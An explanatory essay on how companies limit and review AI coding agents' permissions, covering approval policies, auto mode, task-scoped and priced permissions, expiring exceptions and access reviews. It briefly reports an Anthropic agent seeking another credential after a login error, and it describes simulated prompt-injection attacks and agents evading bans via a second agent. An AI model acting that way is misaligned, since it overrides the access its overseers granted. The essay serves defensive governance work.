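The effect of a mistake in the policy depends on where it occurs. If the list of permitted tool servers is invalid as a whole, Claude Code treats it as empty and allows no servers. If a misplaced comma makes the policy file unreadable, Claude Code reports the error but applies nothing from the file, so an administrator can't safely assume that a broken rule will block the action it was meant to prevent.

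### Approving tools and production changes

When an organization approves third-party apps centrally, teams can still choose among the approved tools and propose new ones. Managed settings can restrict Claude Code to a central list of MCP servers, and developers can then block more servers but not add any. Microsoft recommends giving each agent only a selected set of tools and requiring explicit permission for operations that could do serious harm.

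Approving a tool doesn't determine which credentials employees connect it with. A security team might approve GitHub's MCP server after testing it with a token for one repository, and a developer might then connect it with a classic token for every repository they can access. The review of the tool would still be accurate, but it would be of little use for judging what the agent can actually do. Approval can also go out of date as the work changes, so Microsoft advises companies to require a new approval after any material change to a workflow.

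Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Gusto, a software company, sends its agents' MCP traffic through a central proxy, which lets it check how they use approved tools. The proxy can block particular tools and inspect prompts, so the company can enforce limits there even if employees choose their own tools. The proxy would not help with a tool that an employee connected directly.

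Companies often require a second person to approve changes to production systems. The team decides what to change and usually who will review it. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with additional approval for deletions, data exports and privilege changes. It also advises every service to check authorization on each call instead of trusting an earlier check. If the production system itself requires the second approval, a developer can't remove the requirement by changing a setting in the coding agent.

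The requirement can fail if some roles can skip it, as probably happened at Amazon, or if reviewers approve by habit. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If two equally inattentive people reviewed each command and made independent mistakes, at least one of them would catch a dangerous command about 25 per cent of the time. Colleagues who share assumptions, or who each rely on the other to look closely, would do worse. Reviewers who see only a few important changes a week might do much better, but the approval experiments tested people deciding alone and can't show how much better.

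### Defaults and broad allow-rules

Companies can govern agents without forbidding anything by setting defaults, which apply to everyone who doesn't change them. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set their own default kept it unless they chose to switch. Large corporate customers initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to consider the change.

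While the check runs, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Nearly half of its command-line users had such a rule in June 2026, so the new default limited many local grants without anyone having to find or delete them. But the rules remain in users' settings files and apply again as soon as the user switches modes. An administrator who wants to disable them permanently has to make Claude Code ignore all of the developers' own rules.

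An organization can also list actions that the check must block even if the user asks for them. This is almost a fixed limit, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company that accepts the vendor's default lets the vendor decide, and the vendor may change the default again. Administrators can avoid this by setting their own default or turning auto mode off.

Anthropic supported the change with a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not randomly assign sessions to the two kinds of review.

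The difference could come entirely from which sessions were flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and 63 in each group contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automated ones, including all the harmful sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the check had prevented no harm.

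Users may also choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if people review them well.

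The check may still be safer than ordinary manual approval. In the experiment where it and the testers reviewed the same commands, it blocked far more of the dangerous ones than they did. The safety company Apollo Research also tested it with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were designed to make it fail, so these figures don't show how often it fails in ordinary work. Together, the two tests are a better reason to use the check than the comparison of flagged sessions, but none of this evidence measures how much harm it prevents in a company.

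### Permissions chosen for each task

A company could also set permissions afresh for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a design that does this. Each department's role has a fixed limit, and a small language model predicts from the task description which permissions the agent needs. The agent gets a permission only if the role allows it and the model predicts a need for it. Further rules ban certain combinations. Companies rarely set permissions this finely for employees because someone would have to handle each request, but an agent's task already arrives as text that software can read.

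Noyan trained the model on 500 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, then tested it on another 100. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 based on its risk, and an agent with all 15 had a total of 31. The role limits alone reduced the average total to about 22, a drop of 27.9 per cent. Adding the model reduced it to about 5, a drop of 84.4 per cent from 31.

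This measure also counts permissions the design wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. In the test, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With so few tasks, the true share for similar work could plausibly be from 16 to 32 per cent. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable model should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and reach a set level of precision. No setting met both conditions.

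Changing the model didn't remove the trade-off. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in only 11 per cent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent. At comparable settings, the small model's rates were 21 and 23 per cent. Much of its excess risk came from a single permission to read databases. Noyan argues that splitting such broad permissions according to how sensitive the data is would now help more than improving the model. That seems right, because no model can grant access to harmless records alone if the only available permission also covers confidential ones.

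The team still writes the task description, which is one way the limit could fail. Employees might learn that a request to "maintain the customer database" gets broader access than a request to correct one address. An attacker who can add text to the description could exploit the same weakness. The evaluation's 600 tasks were all legitimate, so they don't show how the model would respond to either kind of manipulation.

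### Bans that block ordinary work

Noyan's bans on combinations show how difficult it is to write a general rule. They forbade reading a database and making web requests together, for example, or reading uploaded files and making web requests. When the model that predicted permissions was working, these bans removed nothing, because no forbidden combination got through. Noyan then tested them without the model, so that each agent started with everything its department's role allowed:

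| Department | Reduction in weighted permissions | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal and Compliance | 0% | 0% |

Every department's role included permission to read uploaded files, so the ban took web requests away from analytics agents even when their task involved no uploaded file. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in the pair that blocked it. Noyan recommends enforcing a ban only when an agent tries to use the second permission after using the first. This would avoid blocking the other 56 tasks, but Noyan has not tested it.

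Exemptions can make a ban ineffective. Noyan's ban on combining database access with external email exempted four of the six departments because the company's written policy allowed their work. No role in the other two departments included both permissions, so the ban restricted nobody in this test, although it would still have appeared on the company's list of safeguards. It could take effect later if a role in one of those two departments gained both permissions and nobody exempted it.

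Teams working under such a ban can usually choose which of the conflicting permissions their agent needs. But they may get around the ban by giving the other permission to a second agent that communicates with the first. Parkinson and colleagues partly address this by having agents that share a task also share a history of what they have accessed. Their design can't follow information passed to an unrelated agent.

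### Whether hard limits drive work out of sight

A developer who keeps running into a limit may move the work somewhere the company can't see it. The studies of workplace security give this objection some support, since employees told Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse that they found their own solutions when official help was slow. But none of these studies measured how people respond to hard limits on AI agents, or whether the hidden work does more harm than the limits prevent.

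Strict settings can stop harmless work. If a company makes Claude Code accept only central permission rules, Cowork loses its advance permission to save files in the folder a user has connected. Anthropic notes that in a session that normally asks before making edits, Cowork can't show the prompt and reports each attempt as blocked. An administrator can fix this with a rule for the relevant folders. Until then, an employee with a deadline has a good reason to use another program.

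The usual reply is that employees have less reason to evade a limit if the approved route is easy to use. Vorwerck gives two examples in customer stories for Anthropic. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started building his own automated check because colleagues hated approval prompts but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. He dropped the project when auto mode became available. An engineer at Gusto said he preferred auto mode to bypassing the checks because it protected against planted instructions, and that it was much faster than answering prompts.

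These stories are weak evidence, since Anthropic chose the customers and sells the product. Nothing suggests Zhou had hidden his project from Nuro, so his story shows an official tool replacing a homemade one, not a fall in hidden use. Research on shadow IT suggests that a good official tool may not be enough. The objection therefore has somewhat better support than the reply, though mostly from workplaces without agents.

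Developers are probably more likely to move work where the company can't see it if a limit often blocks legitimate tasks. A ban on deleting production databases would interrupt few developers, but a system that withholds a needed permission from nearly a quarter of tasks would give many of them a reason to work around it. A company could check for this by counting new personal tokens and unapproved applications in the weeks after a limit takes effect, although the count would miss work on private accounts or devices.

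## Exceptions that expire, cost something and are reviewed

Even a sensible limit will sometimes block work that a company wants done. Suppose a company bars agents from writing to its customer database, and a software migration then garbles 4,000 postal addresses there. An agent could repair them in a day, so an exception is reasonable. But if nobody withdraws the access afterwards, the exception becomes permanent.

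### One exception from request to removal

The support team wants the repair, so it requests the exception and names the agent, the task, the records and the rule that prohibits it. The head of customer data decides, because her department would suffer most of the harm from a damaged or leaked database. If she were responsible only for breaches, she would have little reason to approve anything, so she should also be responsible for whether the addresses are correct.

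She lets the agent change the address field of those 4,000 records for 14 days. During that time the agent can't use its email tool, which makes it harder for a planted instruction to get customer data out. The expiry date is built into the agent's credential, so the access ends even if everyone forgets about it. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which administrators who handled temporary needs case by case tended to grant too much access or forgot to remove it.

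The log records every change under the exception's number, so a reviewer can compare what the agent did with what the team asked for. After the 14 days, the head of customer data checks whether the agent changed anything other than addresses. If 300 addresses still need repair, she can renew the exception for those 300 instead of all 4,000.

If the team makes the same request after every migration, the ban no longer fits the work. The company should then either fix the migration software or openly change the rule, for example by letting agents correct addresses at any time. Parkinson and colleagues propose a regular audit that would prompt this decision. The owner would get a recommendation to make a permission permanent if the agent has borrowed it in enough of its recent tasks, and to remove a permanent permission if the agent hasn't used it. The researchers point out that frequent use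 shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time.

People can debate and reverse an open change, whereas a fifth renewal is easy to approve without much thought. The procedure must also be quick, or the support team may use an employee's token instead.

### Paying for exceptional access

The US military had a similar problem with secret documents. In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the classification system for the Defense Department and found that frustrated users were avoiding it. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), drone imagery from Iraq counted as unclassified, and its users improvised their own ways to protect it. Others gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings more easily.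 JASON also called the process of clearing individuals "glacially slow", The Washington Times (2004) reported.

JASON proposed deciding how many secrets the country could afford to lose each year, then sharing information up to that level of risk. The number had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. JASON suggested tracking the risk with tokens, each representing the risk of giving an average person with a Secret clearance electronic access to one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, which would encourage people to choose safer access.

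But JASON gave no method for calculating the price, as Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) noted in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*. They defined the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. Their system allowed any access with a risk below a soft boundary and refused any above a hard boundary. Between the two, it allowed the access but took precautions such as closer auditing, and deducted the amount above the soft boundary from the user's "risk credit". With boundaries at 20 and 100, for example, an access with a risk of 35 would use 15 units of credit.

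This brings exceptions inside the system, where someone can count them. Cheng and colleagues warned that heavy use of ad hoc exceptions could create unlimited risk and defeat the purpose of having a policy. In their design, the total risk from exceptions can't exceed the sum of everyone's credit. That limit holds only if the risk estimates are right. They admitted that the probabilities were guesses but replied that every access policy rests on guesses, which is fair, since a ban does too. But if a company underestimates the risk of some kind of access by a factor of ten, its employees can take ten times as much of that risk as it intended.

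Salim and colleagues also objected that people with high clearances received the most credit, and could therefore do the most damage, and that nobody paid for the permissions they already had. In their budget-aware model, employees pay for every use of a permission, at a price based on the worst damage it could do. In one example, a hospital assigns a cost of 2 units to each leaked patient record, so a query that returns up to 10 records costs 20 units and one that returns up to 100 costs 200. A limited budget therefore prevents an employee from copying the whole database, even if they are entitled to see every record.

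A permission outside the employee's role costs more, and the price is infinite if it would combine two roles that must be kept separate. In another example, an intern has 200 units a week, and a task that would normally cost 7 units costs her 35 because it isn't part of her job. She can still do it in an emergency without waiting for approval, but at most five times a week, and running out of budget would draw an auditor's attention.

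The model also gives employees a reason to want roles with fewer permissions, because unnecessary permissions make each task more expensive. Normally an extra permission costs them nothing, so they have reason to ask for as many as possible.

Budgets also cause problems. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* and similar work left open how large a budget should be, a question that *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* set out to address. If a hospital sets the budget too low, staff may be unable to open records they need. In Salim and colleagues' scheme, unused units expire at the end of each period, so people may spend them just to avoid losing them. Pricing every task also takes a lot of work, and people would have to think about prices all day on top of doing their jobs.

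### A running price for an agent's permissions

An agent can compare prices before every action without getting tired of it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore adapted the idea in October 2026, in the design they call elastic least privilege. Above the small amount of authority that the agent always has, it pays for each permission by the minute, whether or not it uses it. The price is:

cost per minute = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

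Each *w* is the weight of one extra permission, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). Each *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests, which starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many requests recently. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the three dangerous properties that the session has acquired: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally.

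With one property, *s* is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the agent could pay. Without a surcharge, a single permission has these prices:

| Properties in the session | Read, per minute | Write, per minute | Administer, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 9 | 27 |
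| All three | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent has borrowed, so when the agent goes from one property to two, the price of the permissions it already holds doubles. Permissions also expire. In the paper's example, read permissions last at most 60 minutes and write permissions at most 20.

The build repair in the GitHub example shows how the price is meant to work. The agent has read text from strangers, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes the agent asks for write access, which adds a second property and raises *s* to 3. The earlier request has raised the surcharge on the new permission to about 1.22, so the two permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent gives them up after another six minutes, having spent 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. It would have spent 240 units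 if it had held both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

The agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. If a request is otherwise permitted but exceeds the remaining budget, the owner has to decide. In the simulated attack, the agent borrowed eight private repositories and then ran short of budget. The owner then received one request covering 22 repositories, even though the task was to summarize public issues. An owner is more likely to notice a problem with that request than with 22 separate prompts.

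The budget limits how long an agent holds permissions, not how much harm it can do with them. The attacked agent in the simulation kept every repository it borrowed. If it had copied each one and returned it after a minute, it could have read about 40 private repositories in 41 minutes under the same formula and settings. The ban on combining all three properties would still have kept it from publishing the code through any channel the system controls. A company would need a separate limit on the number of sensitive resources an agent may open.

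Elastic least privilege is untested, so nobody knows whether agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. It also doesn't fear an audit, which was supposed to make people careful with their budgets. An attacker could use up an agent's budget to block legitimate work, or identify sensitive resources by their high prices.

Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privileges, agents that see prices but have no enforced budget, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. If seeing prices reduces excess access without enforcement, companies could adopt prices cheaply. If only the enforced budget reduces it, showing agents the prices adds little.

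### Why access reviews remove so little

Most companies rely on a simpler method, the periodic access review. Software lists who has which permission, and managers or application owners choose whether to keep or remove each one. Financial and health regulations often require such reviews. According to *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), a large organization may need hundreds of reviewers to check more than 100,000 permissions.

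In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed practitioners about what makes these reviews difficult. The problems included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. A reviewer needs to know what each person does and why they received the permission, but the list often shows only a technical name. Reviewing also isn't the managers' main job. Some organizations hold reviews every quarter, though one a year would be enough, because they expect some to fail for lack of participation.

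Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface that showed more of this context and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 people. Their interface made reviewers more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Better software can evidently save reviewers time without improving their decisions much.

As a result, reviewers keep nearly everything. Baumer and colleagues cite a case study in which reviewers removed 1.2 per cent of the permissions they reviewed. Ten experts they interviewed estimated that about 23 per cent of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. That estimate doesn't come from the company in the case study, but the gap is too large to depend on the exact figure. If 2,000 of a company's 10,000 permissions are excessive and a review removes 120, then even if every removal is correct,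 1,880 excessive permissions remain, and they now have a recent approval.

Reviewers may be approving permissions out of habit, but the 1.2 per cent alone can't establish that. They may read the list carefully and still not know which permissions are unnecessary. Like the administrators who hear at once when a removal breaks something, reviewers have more reason to keep access than to remove it, and they share the blame for keeping a permission with everyone who approved it earlier.

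Baumer and colleagues removed most of these obstacles in an experiment with 102 participants, mainly students of business informatics and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in an invented marketing department, half of them excessive, using a document that explained every team's work. Participants spent an average of 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision, and found roughly three quarters of the excessive permissions. People can therefore review access fairly well when they have the facts and no colleague will be annoyed. But participants still kept 56 per cent of the permissions when 50 per cent would have been correct, perhaps because people tend to leave things as they are.

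The experiment also tested default answers. One group started with every permission marked "keep", another with every permission marked "remove", and a third with no default. The "remove" group removed about 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 in the group without a default. Participants found the review less frustrating when there was a default, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Two participants accepted the default for every permission.

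Several of the researchers worked for Nexis, whose review software they used. This is less concerning because the main result was that a simple feature of such software did not improve accuracy. Another limitation is that the students had no real colleagues or business at risk. Kern (2026), a dissertation by one of the researchers, likewise concludes that access reviews have limited effect despite the resources companies spend on them.

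### Reviewing an agent's permissions

An agent's access can change several times between annual reviews, so a yearly list will miss most short exceptions. The reviewer may also know less about the agent than about an employee. A manager has some idea of what each team member does, but when several teams share an agent, there may be no one who knows all of its tasks.

Reviewing one permission at a time can also miss a dangerous combination, as when one owner approves an agent's access to a mailbox and another approves its access to customer records. Reviewers should therefore see a single page listing everything the agent can reach, including through its tools, and one person should approve the combination.

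Agents make it easier to find out whether a permission is necessary. A company can copy an agent into a test environment, remove the permission and have it repeat some of last month's tasks. If it still completes them, the permission was probably unnecessary for that work. Testing an employee this way would waste the employee's time. The test will miss rare tasks, such as a year-end report, so someone who knows the work still has to review the result.

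Expiry works like the "remove" default in the student experiment, because access ends unless someone acts. The experiment suggests that expiry will reduce the number of permissions but also end some that people need. For an agent, losing a needed permission may do little harm if the agent reports the loss and someone can restore access within minutes. It does more harm if the agent is running overnight or looks for another credential, as one of Anthropic's agents did after a login error.

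### Someone to answer for the agent

Someone has to receive the expiry notice and know whether the work still matters. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security vendor Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. He said the security chief should be responsible for the controls, including what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Otherwise, he said, the security department becomes responsible for business decisions by default.

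This division would give the decision to the person who gains from the agent's work, so that person must also bear the consequences when something goes wrong. If the owner of 60 agents approves every renewal and never has to explain one, listing that owner in a register gives the company little more than a name for the incident report. Someone must also take over ownership when the owner changes jobs. A simple rule is to suspend an agent's exceptions until a new owner accepts them.

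In Illumio's survey, only a quarter of respondents named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Nandakumara says this is because companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they put off restricting it until they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". An owner with a fixed review date would at least have to decide whether to restrict the agent.

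Nandakumara said that financial regulators have gone furthest, and that Britain's senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their areas, and APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, both expect a named person to answer for AI outcomes. The British regime has the force of law, but only for financial firms, and a duty to name someone doesn't in itself require exceptions to expire. For most other private companies, AI guidance from public bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary, so they have to set their own rules for exceptions and decide to enforce them.

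### Measures of erosion

A company can use its own records to see whether exceptions are becoming the rule. The following five measures are inferences from the evidence on renewals, reviews and dangerous combinations, and nobody has shown that they predict incidents. Each can also change for harmless reasons:

| Measure | Possible sign of erosion | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active exceptions per team | The number grows faster than the team's use of agents | The team has started to report exceptions it used to hide |
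| Median age of active exceptions | It rises from quarter to quarter | One long project needs the same access throughout |
| Share renewed unchanged | Nearly all renewals keep the same scope | The original scope was already narrow |
| Share of granted permissions used | It is low or falling | Some permissions are for emergencies |
| Agents with all three dangerous properties | The number rises, especially among unsupervised agents | The company has improved its labels and found existing cases |

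The measures are more informative together. Suppose one team has 30 active exceptions with a median age of three weeks, and narrows or ends most of them at renewal. Another team has eight, with a median age of 14 months, and has renewed all of them unchanged. The first team probably has a limit that doesn't fit its work, and the company should consider changing that limit. Erosion is more likely in the second team, although a count alone would rank it as safer.

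The median age can also mislead. If a team has ten exceptions that are 400 days old and adds 11 new ones, its median age drops to almost zero, but all ten old exceptions are still there. A company should also look at the oldest ones. Converting an exception into a permanent permission improves the first three measures without reducing anyone's access, so the company should count those conversions separately and check whether a team has replaced five narrow exceptions with one broad one.

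The share of permissions used is the hardest to measure because, as Kern points out, usage logs are often unavailable. If the share is low, the company at least knows which permissions to question, but a high share is weak evidence that agents need their permissions, because they sometimes use access they could do without.

The number of agents with all three properties is probably the best warning of the five, because it measures exposure to a specific way of stealing data rather than the amount of paperwork. The count should include properties an agent gets from different teams' grants and from its tools, and should separate supervised agents from those that run alone. An unsupervised agent with all three deserves attention before even a hundred expired requests to read a public calendar.

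JASON's idea of a tolerable loss is useful because a number is easier to ignore if nobody has said in advance what would be too high. A company might decide that no agent may have all three properties without supervision, and that no exception may pass its third renewal without a decision on the limit itself. It would do best to set these thresholds before it sees the current figures, since otherwise it may choose ones it already meets.

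Finally, a company can test the reviewers. It could add 20 unnecessary dummy permissions to a review of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers remove. In a normal review, nobody knows in advance which permissions are unnecessary, so a low removal rate could mean that few are. If the reviewers keep 19 of the 20 dummies, the low rate more likely means that they are missing unnecessary permissions.
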